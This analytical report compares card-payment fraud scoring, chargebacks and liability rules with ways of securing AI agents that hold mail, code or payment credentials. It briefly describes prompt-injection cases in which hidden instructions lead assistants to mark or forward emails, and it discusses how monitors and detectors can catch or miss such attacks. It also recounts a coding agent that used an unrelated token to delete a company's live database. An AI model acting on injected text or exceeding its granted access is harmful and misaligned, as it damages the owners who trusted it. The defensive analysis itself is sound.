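Besides approving or declining, an issuer can challenge the customer by asking for further proof of identity, such as a fingerprint or a one-time code. Online, this usually happens just before the authorization request and depends on a separate score, based on details such as the device, its network address and past transactions.

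The best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose approving a fraudulent $150 charge costs the issuer $150, and declining a genuine one costs $5 in lost fees and goodwill. If p is the probability of fraud, declining is cheaper than approving when 150p is greater than 5(1 − p), or p is above about 3.2%. Suppose also that a challenge always stops a thief and costs the issuer 10 cents by annoying the customer. A challenge is then cheaper than approving when 150p is greater than 0.10, or p is above about 0.07%, so it can be worth challenging payments that are almost certainly genuine.

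Real challenges are less reliable, since a scammer may have persuaded the customer to approve. A mail host would struggle to do this calculation at all, because it could estimate p for a request to forward a message but has no figure to use in place of the $150.

### A view across merchants

Issuers can score charges from a florist and an airline with the same model because card messages use the same format for the amount, merchant and currency. Issuers also see both businesses' charges, so they can find patterns that neither business could find alone.

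In card testing, for example, criminals guess card details or try out stolen ones by submitting many charges and noting which go through. If they spread the attempts over many shops, each shop sees only a few declined payments, but the network sees thousands of related attempts. Visa counted 35% more card testing in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while losses linked to the cards involved fell by 21.4%, according to Nairametrics' *Visa Report* (2026). Visa also blocked three times as many of these attempts as in the previous six months.

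These are Visa's figures about its own defenses, and losses may have fallen partly for other reasons, such as issuers replacing exposed cards sooner. But separate shops probably couldn't have blocked the same attempts without pooling their data.

It also helps that the buyer doesn't control the score. Even if a hijacked assistant changes what it tries to buy, it can't change the issuer's threshold or erase two years of account history. The separation is incomplete because the device details and network address come from the buyer's side, and a careful thief can imitate them.

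Visa also scores requests for new payment tokens. If a request looks suspicious, Visa's token service can ask for extra authentication (Visa, 2025). This can help stop card-enrollment fraud before the criminal's phone receives a token, after which every purchase from it may look normal. A mail host could similarly check a new app when an owner connects it. That would help against malicious apps, but not if someone later hijacks a trustworthy assistant.

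### Disputes as training labels

Visa's score for online authentication comes from a supervised machine-learning model, which learns from past examples labeled as fraudulent or genuine. Visa's brochure doesn't specify where those labels come from, but disputes are an obvious source. When a cardholder says she never made a purchase, her issuer can label the original request as fraud, and the next version of the model can learn from it.

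Dispute labels arrive late. If a criminal starts using a new trick on Monday, a cardholder may not notice until her statement arrives three weeks later. Until then, nothing in the records distinguishes the fraudulent payments from the genuine ones. An issuer that retrained its model every night and treated each undisputed payment as genuine would train it to treat the new trick as safe.

Challenges and employee reviews supply labels much sooner. A customer who answers "No, that wasn't me" labels the payment as fraud within seconds. But these labels cover only payments that already looked suspicious, so a model trained on them alone would mostly learn about kinds of fraud it could already catch. Issuers still need the slower labels to identify the fraud they missed.

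Neither source is perfectly accurate. People dispute purchases they have forgotten making, and some scam victims never report their losses. A declined payment can't lead to a dispute, so the issuer may never find out that it turned away a genuine customer unless she complains.

An agent's owner gets nothing like a card statement for her mailbox. In the earlier example, a hidden instruction made an assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read. The owner may miss the deadline without ever learning why, so nobody would label the request as malicious. Attacks that leave no sign in the agent's reply are the least likely to be labeled. The example comes from a contest in which nearly all the successful attacks had to leave no such sign.

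Developers can make up some of the shortage with staged attacks. The contest produced a large collection of attempts whose purpose was known from the start. These examples can help train a detector, but they come from people trying to win a contest. They also don't show how often real attacks occur or what harmless requests look like in a real mailbox.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a mail host receives 1,000,000 requests from agents, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. These figures are invented, but many people would consider this a good detector.

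| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts (about 0.9%) are correct. At one minute per alert, an employee would need about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks, to review them all.

The detector's accuracy is 99%, because it handles almost all legitimate requests correctly. A detector that never flagged anything would score 99.99%, so accuracy is not very informative when attacks are rare. Visa told reporters in South Africa that its AI fraud detection was between 92% and 98% accurate, compared with about 25% for rule-based systems, according to TechCentral's *Visa lays groundwork for AI payments in South Africa*. Without the fraud rate and the number of false alarms, nobody can tell from these figures what share of Visa's alerts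 are correct.

The same calculation applies to card companies, but their fraud rate may be higher. In a survey that two Visa companies commissioned and Visa cites, online merchants reported that an average of 3.5% of orders were fraudulent. At that rate, the detector in the example would produce 31,500 true alerts and 9,650 false ones, so about 77% of its alerts would be correct. But fraud is probably much rarer across all card payments, which include purchases made in person with a chip card.

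The invented false-alarm rate of 1% may also be too low. In the same survey, 65% of merchants reported wrongly challenging or declining 2% to 10% of legitimate customers. At a 3.5% fraud rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, only about a quarter of the alerts would flag actual fraud.

A poor detector is useful when challenges are easy for the customer to answer. An alert that is right 0.9% of the time falls well short of the 3.2% needed to justify declining the $150 charge, but it is far above the 0.07% needed to justify a challenge. The bank can send the customer a notification that she can deal with in a few seconds. If she makes 100 card purchases a year, a 1% false-alarm rate interrupts her about once a year.

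Her assistant could easily make 1,000 API requests a day, and the same rate would interrupt her 10 times a day. She would probably stop reading the questions within a week.

Issuers can also improve their rules over time by measuring their mistakes. Visa reports that one issuer reduced its false-positive ratio, usually the number of good payments flagged for each fraud caught, by 90% in eight months. Measured by amount, the ratio fell by 70%, which suggests that the remaining mistakes were more often on large payments. These figures come from a seller's case study of a single customer. To improve its own rules, a mail host would need to find out which of its alerts were wrong.

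Another option is to raise an alert only when two tests flag the same activity. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the two together would catch 81 of the 100 attacks and produce about 100 false alerts, so nearly half the alerts would be correct. Independence is difficult to achieve, however, because almost any test would flag an owner who moves her whole archive to a new mail host.

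False alarms are a smaller problem for rules that legitimate requests almost never break. For example, a list of approved payout accounts will seldom block a genuine payout. In Hartman's design for a credential broker, the operator plants fake credentials, called canaries, that no agent should ever use, and any attempt to use one ends the session. This rule can catch an agent that looks for credentials to steal, but not one that uses its own mail access to forward a contract.

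### What a test would have to measure

The base-rate problem also affects how much testing a detector needs. ScopeGate, the tool-call checker, allowed all 10 harmless calls in one of its tests. A checker with a 1% false-alarm rate would also pass that test about 90% of the time, so the result is little evidence of how often ScopeGate would block harmless calls in daily use. A program with fixed rules is, however, easier to inspect than a statistical detector.

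In the mail host example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or roughly one in 11,000, for half the alerts to be right. To show with reasonable confidence that a detector's rate was below 0.01%, testers would need to run about 30,000 ordinary requests without a single false alarm. Those requests would also have to resemble real work, including the unusual tasks people give assistants.

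Published success rates for prompt injection don't measure how many legitimate actions the safeguards stop. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 with and without safeguards, for example, show only how much protection the safeguards added. An owner needs both figures, because a detector that blocked every action would reduce the attack success rate to zero.

### Who could score an agent's requests

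Nobody in an agent's chain of requests sees as much as a card issuer does. Three parties each see part of it.

| Party | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| API provider | Every customer's requests to its own service | The owner's instructions, or what the agent does elsewhere |
| Broker's operator | One customer's requests to several services | Other customers' requests, or the conversation |
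| Agent's developer, if it hosts the agent | The conversation and tool results of many users | What happens at the API provider afterward |

The API provider is best placed to spot an attack on many accounts. Suppose a criminal sends the same hostile email to a million mailboxes, and 1,000 assistants forward contracts to the same address overnight. Each request may look acceptable on its own, but the mail host can see all of them, much as a card network can see card testing across many shops. The mail host also holds the email that started the attack and could remove the remaining copies.

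The mail host would have much more trouble judging the single request to mark the contract email as read, because owners and their assistants mark messages as read all day. The mail host also can't tell whether an agent wrote a request that comes through a broker, so it can't apply a stricter standard to agents unless somebody identifies them.

A broker's operator can notice combinations of requests across services. An agent that reads 200 private files from a code host and then uploads something to a public website may deserve attention, even if neither action would look alarming on its own. But if the broker serves one small company, the operator has only that company's history for comparison. When a new kind of request appears, the operator can't check whether 10,000 other customers have started making the same request because of a software update.

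The agent's developer has the most useful context. It can see that the owner asked for a summary of urgent mail, that a marketing message contained instructions, and that the agent then marked an unrelated contract email as read. A program given this context has a much better chance of recognizing the attack than the mail host does. But if that program is a language model, the hostile text may fool it too, especially if it is a copy of the agent's model.

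The developer could show the monitor only the owner's instructions and the proposed action, not the hostile email. The monitor would then have a good chance of catching a payout to a stranger if the owner had asked only for a summary. It would be less likely to catch a message being wrongly marked as read if she had asked the assistant to tidy up her mail, because that action could be part of the job.

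The developer is also less independent than an issuer, since it built the agent whose actions it would be judging. If the owner runs the model on her own computer, the developer may not see those actions at all.

The parties could share what they know. For instance, a developer could send the mail host a signed summary of the owner's instructions with each request. The mail host would then have to understand summaries from many developers, and the owner might not want the host to know everything she tells her assistant. Card networks avoid much of this difficulty because they can score a charge without knowing why the customer is making the purchase.

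### Behavioral baselines in a credential broker

Hartman's draft for a credential broker comes close to an issuer's process. When an agent asks for access, a policy program compares the request with fixed rules and with a behavioral baseline, which is a record of the agent's past access. It then chooses one of three routes:

- It approves a low-risk request within the baseline automatically, in less than 10 milliseconds.
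- It sends a moderate-risk request outside the baseline to a person, and refuses it if she doesn't reply in time. The default limit is five minutes.
- It requires a person to approve a destructive or administrative request with a stronger check, such as a hardware security key.

This resembles an issuer's choice between approving and challenging, and it sensibly puts the decision outside the agent's control. But in Hartman's preferred arrangement, the broker makes the decision when it issues a short-lived token and doesn't see the requests that follow. It might approve 60 seconds of access to a mailbox without knowing whether the agent will read one message or 500. Hartman calls monitoring after the token is issued highly valuable and recommends a way to cut off access partway through, but he leaves both to the most advanced version of the system.

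A baseline works best when normal behavior is regular. Hartman himself explains that agents are often irregular, because one might need to write to Slack for one task and have administrator access to GitHub for the next. An agent with such varied work will keep triggering alerts. An assistant that only tidies mail is more predictable, but a harmful request to mark a message as read would fall within its baseline.

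New agents have no baseline, and Hartman lists the period when the broker is still learning one as a remaining risk. If an attacker hijacks an agent during its first week, the broker may record the attack as normal behavior. A card issuer, by contrast, can compare a new customer with millions of other cardholders.

A broker that served many companies could make similar comparisons. Hartman describes a hosted version run by an outside company for its customers, and suggests that existing cloud security firms could offer it. Such a firm might notice the same strange request at 50 companies at once. He requires the firm to keep each customer's policies and credentials separate, so it would need a way to share warning signs without sharing the customers' data.

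Under the draft, each request includes a written justification, such as "Post weekly standup summary", but the policy program must ignore it so that a hijacked agent can't use it to get past the automatic check. A hijacked agent can still try to persuade the person who approves unusual requests, because the justification appears on her screen. This risk remains even if operators follow the specification, contrary to Hartman's conclusion that the rule eliminates the risk from misleading justifications.

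Hartman also tries to keep approvers alert. The broker can limit how many requests an agent sends, impose a pause after several approvals in a row, and occasionally present a harmless request as suspicious to check whether the approver is paying attention. These ideas are reasonable, but his draft reports no detection or false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show how many requests an approver would face or how many attacks she would catch.

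### When the shopper is an agent

Agents also make card scoring harder. Issuers look at the customer's device, network address and habits. If a company runs thousands of shopping agents in one data center, many customers' purchases may come from the same few network addresses in quick succession. Rapid automated purchases are also typical of criminals. According to Digital Commerce 360, Visa has recorded a 25% increase worldwide in malicious transactions started by bots, and a 40% increase in the United States.

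Issuers that block all automated purchases will turn away genuine customers, but learning to accept these purchases may let in more criminals. In PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar*, Visa executive Rubail Birwadker says that online shops usually authenticate a customer at a particular moment, while an agent will require continuous checks on its behavior. He expects those checks to need very different data than an ordinary online purchase does.

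Visa's main answer so far is to identify the agent. According to Visa's announcement, its Trusted Agent Protocol is meant to help merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots. Visa (2026) also says that in its work with OpenAI, it will restrict payment tokens to specific agents and uses and continuously monitor for fraud. An issuer that knows a purchase came from a recognized agent can stop treating the data center's address as suspicious. But a hijacked agent would still pass an identity check, so the issuer still has to judge what the agent is buying.

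At an industry event in June 2026, Visa (2026) announced an "Agent Score" that rates merchants' websites on whether agents can navigate them and complete tasks. Despite its name, it is not a fraud score for agents. The "token assurance signal", announced at the same event, is closer to fraud scoring. Visa evaluates how a payment token was first issued and how its holder has used it since, then gives the issuer a measure of trust for each transaction. The signal applies to tokens in general, including those that agents use. Visa also announced a fraud model trained on billions of transactions, which it says will reduce wrongful declines. The announcement gave no error rates for the signal or the model.

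By September, Visa and Mastercard had both released products for managing the risks of AI agents (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*). They are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents, which is meant to make agent payments simpler for service providers, agent platforms and marketplaces while keeping strong safeguards (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). Visa (2026) says that more than 175 issuers in 45 markets had joined its program for testing agent payments by November. Mail hosts and code hosts have no comparable network that can give them all the same signal.

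Even a reliable fraud score wouldn't catch an agent that buys the wrong thing by mistake. In November 2026, Visa published a benchmark in which 22 AI models each attempted 15 shopping tasks three times. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. So in about 23% of all runs, the model bought something that didn't meet the customer's needs, or bought before finding out what they were. The benchmark doesn't yet include checkout or payment, and real shoppers may give clearer instructions than its simulated customers did.

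An issuer would have no obvious reason to stop such a purchase, because the cardholder connected the agent, the merchant is genuine and the price may be normal. If she later disputes the charge as fraud because she never wanted that television, the issuer could label an honest mistake as an attack, and its model could start flagging harmless purchases. In June 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reported that Visa and OpenAI had yet to settle questions including how banks will treat fraud claims on agents' purchases.

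## Chargebacks and the undoing of agent actions

Fraud scoring misses some bad payments, so card networks also let cardholders get their money back through chargebacks. A chargeback can take months and ends with a decision about who bears the loss. People who connect agents to their mail or code have no similar procedure, and a refund wouldn't repair much of the harm an agent can do there.

### From complaint to ruling

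Visa sorts disputes into four categories: fraud, authorization, processing errors, and consumer disputes such as goods that never arrived. Suppose a thief orders the $150 headphones with someone else's card. Visa's June 2024 guide for merchants and a summary of deadlines by Chargeflow give roughly this sequence:

1. The cardholder tells her issuer that she didn't make the purchase. The usual time limit for disputes is 120 days, or up to 540 in some cases of delayed delivery.
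2. The issuer checks whether her complaint fits one of Visa's dispute conditions. If it does, the issuer sends the transaction back to the acquirer.
3. The acquirer deducts $150 from the merchant's account. If the account is empty, the acquirer has to cover the loss.
4. The merchant accepts the dispute or sends evidence against it through the acquirer. Visa allows 30 days for each stage, but the acquirer often gives the merchant less.
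5. If the banks still disagree after a further exchange, called pre-arbitration, the case can go to Visa for a ruling. The deadline for filing is 10 days.

If the cardholder complained on day 120 and the banks used two full 30-day stages, the case could reach Visa around day 190. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) covers similar stages, plus an appeal after the ruling. According to Chargebacks911's *The Mastercard Chargeback Arbitration Process*, most Mastercard holders also have 120 days to complain, and an issuer continuing the dispute after the merchant's reply has 45 days to begin pre-arbitration. Chargeflow and Chargebacks911 sell dispute services, but they have little to gain from misstating deadlines that their customers can check.

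According to ChargebackStop, another dispute-handling company, Visa's rules automatically assign the loss at the start of fraud and authorization disputes. An online shop that skipped the extra identity check at checkout normally bears the loss at first. If the cardholder passed that check, the shop has protection from fraud disputes, according to Visa's guide.

A shop can still contest an online fraud claim with what Visa calls compelling evidence. It might show that it delivered the headphones to an address that matched the card's billing records, or match three or more details, such as the account login, delivery address, device, email address or phone number, to an earlier purchase that nobody disputed. Under a newer version of the rules, a shop can submit certain evidence before the issuer files the dispute, which may prevent the chargeback. According to Visa's guide, compelling evidence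 doesn't oblige anyone to conclude that the cardholder took part.

### The money comes back and the headphones don't

If the shop loses the dispute, the cardholder gets her $150 back and the thief keeps the headphones. Visa's guide warns merchants that they can lose both the payment and the merchandise. A shop that paid $90 for the headphones loses that $90, plus postage and the staff time spent on the dispute. The chargeback has moved the loss from the cardholder to the shop. Apgar's *Chargebacks*, a report sponsored by Mastercard, puts the disputed card payments that banks charged back to merchants in 2025 at $34 billion.

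A chargeback protects the cardholder well because money is interchangeable. Once she is refunded $150, she is more or less where she started, apart from the hassle. Nothing can replace the privacy she loses if an AI assistant forwards her medical letters to a stranger. A court might award her compensation, but the stranger would still have the letters.

### Five kinds of harm

*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate software through its graphical interface, divides actions into three groups. Reversible actions, such as clearing a draft, leave nothing behind when undone. Compensatable actions have outside effects that another action can offset, as when a cancellation notice follows a mistaken invitation. Irreversible actions have effects that nothing can repair.

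The table applies this kind of sorting to things an agent might do.

| Harm | What reversal requires | Who can do it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | A refund or a successful dispute | The merchant, or the banks and card network | The merchant's loss |
| Deleted file with a backup | An intact copy stored elsewhere | The owner or API provider | The loss of changes made since the copy |
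| Sent message | Stopping it before delivery, or a correction afterward | The mail host at first, then only the sender | Whatever the recipient did or learned |
| Disclosed secret | A replacement, if it is a password or key | The API provider and the owner | Copies of everything else |
| Changed production system | The earlier version, with newer data merged back in | The system's operator | Orders lost or mishandled in the meantime |

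An action's place in such a table can change. *Task-State Governance* lists completed financial settlements as an example of an irreversible action, yet a chargeback routinely compensates a cardholder after the banks have settled. Settlement is final for most purposes, but card network rules provide for a second payment in the opposite direction. An API provider can similarly make some deletions reversible by keeping the deleted data for a while.

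*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that a program can always roll back an agent's context by cutting text from it, but only some of the agent's effects on the outside world can be rolled back. For example, if an assistant forwards a contract, deleting the record from its context doesn't affect the recipient's copy.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry), a coding agent deleted the live database of a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

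The agent found a Railway API token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletion. With one API call, which Crane says took nine seconds, the agent deleted the live data and apparently the backups that Railway stored with it.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

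Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full, and quotes an April 27 message from Crane about the recovery. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Many people read Crane's statement as an account of permanent loss, but it predates the recovery.

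Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the screen for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token allowed far more than it needed to.

A credential broker would have kept the token out of that file, but if it held the same account-wide token, it would still have forwarded the delete request.

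PocketOS had nothing like a cardholder's right to dispute a charge. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours, but its API carried them out at once. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) recounts how another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same API command eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The exchange doesn't show whether anyone checked the offsite backups, but a customer in April couldn't count on a recovery.

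Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Within days, this made an irreversible action reversible without any change to the agent. But the delay covers only whole volumes. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer docrocket-mad had wiped a database by running a command inside it, which left the volume intact. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help. The accepted reply was that Railway couldn't roll back individual database commands unless the customer had made backups. An agent with access to the database could run the same command just as easily.

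### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

An owner can restore a deleted database from one good copy, but to undo a disclosure she would have to destroy every leaked copy.

In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Drift, a sales chat tool owned by Salesloft. They used the tokens to export records from hundreds of companies' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer databases. The attackers decided to export the records, not an AI agent. Drift resembled a compromised credential broker because it held access to many customers' accounts in one place.

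Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20, which ended the attackers' access by that route but couldn't undo the export of customer records. Google's threat researchers reported that the attackers had been searching those records for more credentials, such as cloud keys and passwords. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them.

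Passwords and keys are unusual secrets because their owner can revoke them after a leak, much as an issuer can replace a card number. The rest of the exported records included names, contact details and customers' descriptions of their technical problems, which neither Salesforce nor anyone else could revoke. If a hijacked assistant forwards a contract, its owner can't revoke the information in it either.

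### Compensating actions

Several research teams are designing general ways for agents to undo their actions, and many of the designs build on the saga, a database technique from 1987. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that a saga splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't find a car, it can cancel the hotel and then the flight.

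*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes how a recovery program could do this. The program logs each action as the agent completes it. When a call fails, the program retries the call if the error looks temporary. It then asks the language model for another way to do the job. If no alternative works, it runs the compensating action for each logged step and gives the agent a report so that it can make a new plan.

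The program undoes each step before the earlier steps it depends on. Suppose an assistant creates a mail folder, moves 50 messages into it and then runs into an error. The program moves the messages out before it deletes the folder, because deleting the folder first could delete the messages too.

Other designs differ in when they work out the recovery. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions while planning the job. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions, which a separate "undo agent" reverses if a severity score indicates that the job has made things worse. *POLAR* objects that people can inspect these recoveries only after the actions have run, and argues for working out the recovery path beforehand. That seems right for dangerous actions such as deleting a database, because the owner would want to know beforehand if the agent can't produce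 a credible way to restore it.

These designs have trouble recovering from a hijacked agent's actions. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, an error starts the recovery, but forwarding a contract to a stranger produces no error because the mail host accepts the message and the log records a success. STRATUS doesn't need an error, but its severity score would have to count a normal-looking email as damage. Someone else has to notice the problem first, and by then no compensating action can undo the disclosure.

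The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and that rollback of outside effects, such as payments and deletions, was rarer still. The survey also points out that recovery depends on what the agent recorded when it acted. If an assistant stored a false instruction from a hostile email and acted on it for a month, its owner would have to find every action that followed from that instruction. Most of the surveyed systems don't keep the records she would need.

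For such cases, the five-plane architecture sensibly classifies each action in advance and requires explicit authorization for any that can't be compensated. By its own account, its rollback requirements are further ahead of current production systems than any other part of the design. It also describes a problem with several agents working at once. If one agent moves a meeting and another books a room for the new time, undoing only the move leaves the room booked when there is no meeting.

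### Delaying the action

Delaying an agent's action is often better than compensating for it afterward. In Railway's dashboard, a user can review edits to a project before deploying them, and none takes effect until she does. A mail host could similarly hold an agent's outgoing messages for an hour. It wouldn't have to judge whether a message was malicious, and canceling one before delivery would undo it completely.

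A delay helps only if someone reviews the action before the delay ends. Forty-eight hours is one-sixtieth of the 120 days a cardholder usually has to dispute a payment, and an owner on a week's holiday could miss it entirely. The credential also mustn't let the agent cut the delay short, for instance by emptying the trash after deleting a message. Some jobs can't wait, such as replying to a customer who is on the phone.

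A delay is harder to apply usefully to reading, because an agent can't do anything with a message until it has read it. A delay on outgoing mail would let someone stop a forwarded contract only if the agent had no faster way to send the text elsewhere.

*Task-State Governance* also proposes that the agent's interface mark the steps an undo won't cover. This would prevent an owner from approving a risky job just because she saw an undo button, though it wouldn't repair anything.

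### Authorized, delivered and unwanted

Agent purchases can go through the existing card dispute process, which should make them easier to undo than other agent actions. But the process has no obvious place for one common kind of mistake, which a legal analysis on Mondaq calls a "misauthorized" purchase. In such a purchase, the customer gave a genuine agent authority and the merchant filled the order in good faith, but the customer didn't want what she got.

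Suppose the assistant buys the wrong $150 headphones. They arrive on time and match the shop's description. The owner tries each of Visa's four categories:

- Fraud conditions for online purchases require her to claim that she didn't authorize or take part in the transaction. She connected the agent and asked it to buy headphones.
- Authorization conditions don't fit, because the issuer approved the charge.
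- Processing errors don't fit, because the amount and currency are correct.
- Consumer disputes cover goods that are missing, defective, counterfeit or misrepresented, and these are none of those.

Her best remedy is probably the shop's return policy. If she returns the headphones as the policy allows and the shop keeps her money, she then has grounds to dispute the charge. This works well enough for headphones, but less well for a concert ticket or a nonrefundable flight.

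A customer may be tempted to call her agent's purchase fraud, and she could honestly believe it, since she never saw the order. The shop would then have to use evidence rules written for human shoppers to answer her claim that she took no part. An agent in a data center may not match her usual device or network address, though the shop could still match her login, delivery address and email. Those matches would show only that the order was connected to her, which she doesn't deny.

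Michael Greenwood, an analyst at Juniper Research, says it is unclear what the merchant would have to prove. The merchant might only need to show that the goods arrived as advertised, or it might have to show that the customer consented to the agent buying them. Merchants usually have delivery records, but they ordinarily can't know what the customer told the agent.

The Paypers reports that Chargebacks911 has warned that the payments industry is introducing agent purchases without building a dispute process to match. The company sells software that records what an agent was allowed to do, so it benefits if merchants worry about this. The reported warning includes no count of disputed agent purchases, so it is not evidence that a wave of disputes has begun. The gap in Visa's categories, however, is visible in Visa's own guide. American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents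 registered on its network, which suggests that a network can deal with these cases if it chooses to.

### Mandates and logs as evidence

A signed mandate could settle some of these disputes. If the owner signed a cart containing a particular model at $150, she will struggle to argue that she wanted a different one. A mandate can also support her claim, for example if she signed a limit of $150 and the shop charged $200. Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, which Greenwood describes as a tamper-proof record of the customer's instructions to an agent. He says a merchant may not have such a record if neither company is involved in the purchase.

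Mandates are weaker evidence when the agent had room to choose. Another commentary on Mondaq describes a customer who asks for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair she would never have picked. A record of her exact words would prove what she asked for, but people could still argue about whether those shoes were the best deal. A signature also can't show that she understood what she signed or, as the AP2 test with basketball shoes illustrated, that the agent presented her options honestly.

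Logs can fill in some of this. They might show that the assistant compared eight pairs, read a hostile product description and then changed its choice. But the customer, merchant, payment company and agent platform each hold part of the record, and the platform's log may be evidence against the platform. The Mondaq commentary on running shoes says that companies must be able to authenticate these records, preserve them and link them to a specific transaction. A platform that deletes its logs after 30 days would have no logs for a complaint that arrives on day 120.

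An agent's explanation after the event is much weaker evidence than a log of what it did. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted his database, it wrote a confession that listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed. A language model generates such text in answer to the question and may not be reporting what caused the earlier action. The logged API call identifies the command, the volume and the token.

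A mailbox owner has no chargeback process in which to present this evidence. She can still use the broker's log to see which messages the assistant requested and where it tried to send them, then change exposed passwords and warn the people whose messages have leaked. If the log records only that the assistant contacted the mail host 600 times, she will have to assume that every message has leaked.

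## Who pays when a credential is misused

A broker's log can help a mailbox owner work out what her assistant did, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss. For card payments, laws and network rules largely decide this in advance. These liability rules are the last of the four supports that make card misuse tolerable, and they protect customers best when a stranger clearly made the payment.

### A $2,000 loss under three sets of rules

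Regulation Z covers US credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines a use as unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder makes it without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. She is liable for at most $50, or the value of whatever the thief obtained before she notified the issuer, if that was less. If a pickpocket uses her card to buy a $2,000 laptop in a shop, she pays at most $50 and somebody else has to absorb the rest.

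A cardholder pays nothing if the thief had only the card number and used it online. The issuer can charge her up to $50 only if it has provided a way to identify the card's user, and entering a card number doesn't identify the person entering it. The issuer also has to investigate reasonably before it holds her liable, and it can't reject her claim just because she hasn't filed a police report.

Under the US federal Regulation E, a debit card customer's liability for a stolen card depends on how quickly she tells her bank. *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR) limits it to $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, and to $500 if she takes longer.

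Suppose the thief takes $300 in those two days and another $1,700 before she reports the theft on the tenth day. Her share would be $50 for the first two days plus the $1,700, but the limit reduces that $1,750 to $500. The bank can charge her for the later withdrawals only if it shows that prompt notice would have prevented them. If the thief had taken all $2,000 in the first two days, she would owe only $50 despite reporting late.

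She can lose much more if she ignores her statements. Once the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorized transfer, she has 60 days to report it. If she misses that deadline and the thief then takes $2,000, she can be liable for all of it, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have stopped him.

In the United States, a customer's carelessness doesn't raise the limits on her liability for unauthorized transfers, even if she writes her PIN on her debit card, according to the CFPB's official comments. A bank can't increase her liability by contract either, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains.

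Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), the customer usually bears at most €50 of an unauthorized payment, and nothing if she couldn't have detected the theft beforehand. Unless she acted fraudulently, she also pays nothing if her bank didn't require strong authentication, such as a password plus a code on her phone. But if the bank did require it and she was grossly negligent, she bears the whole loss.

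Belgium's economy ministry had noticed banks citing gross negligence to reject phishing victims' claims. It asked whether a victim who couldn't have detected the theft would keep her protection even if she had been grossly negligent. The European Commission answered that she would not, in the European Banking Authority's *Question ID 2021_6305*.

The table shows the customer's share of a loss of 2,000 in her own currency.

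| Situation | Customer's share |
|---|---|
| US credit card number used online | $0 |
| US credit card stolen and used in a shop | Up to $50 |
| US debit card, theft reported within two business days | Up to $50 |
| US debit card, theft reported later | Up to $500 |
| US debit card, withdrawals after the 60-day deadline | Up to $2,000 |
| EU payment, theft not detectable beforehand | €0 |
| EU payment, theft detectable beforehand | Up to €50 |
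| EU payment, strong authentication and gross negligence | €2,000 |

Card networks often protect cardholders more than the law requires. Their "zero liability" rules can, under certain conditions, reduce the cardholder's share of the loss to nothing, according to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*. The issuer then pays first and may pass the loss to the merchant through a chargeback.

Businesses get much less protection. A company with 10 or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to be liable for more than $50 in unauthorized charges, although the $50 limit still applies to its employees. State law governs wire transfers and commercial payment orders. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, an unauthorized payment generally binds the customer if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to. A company could therefore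 lose the full $2,000 where a consumer would lose $50.

### The EU's replacement rules

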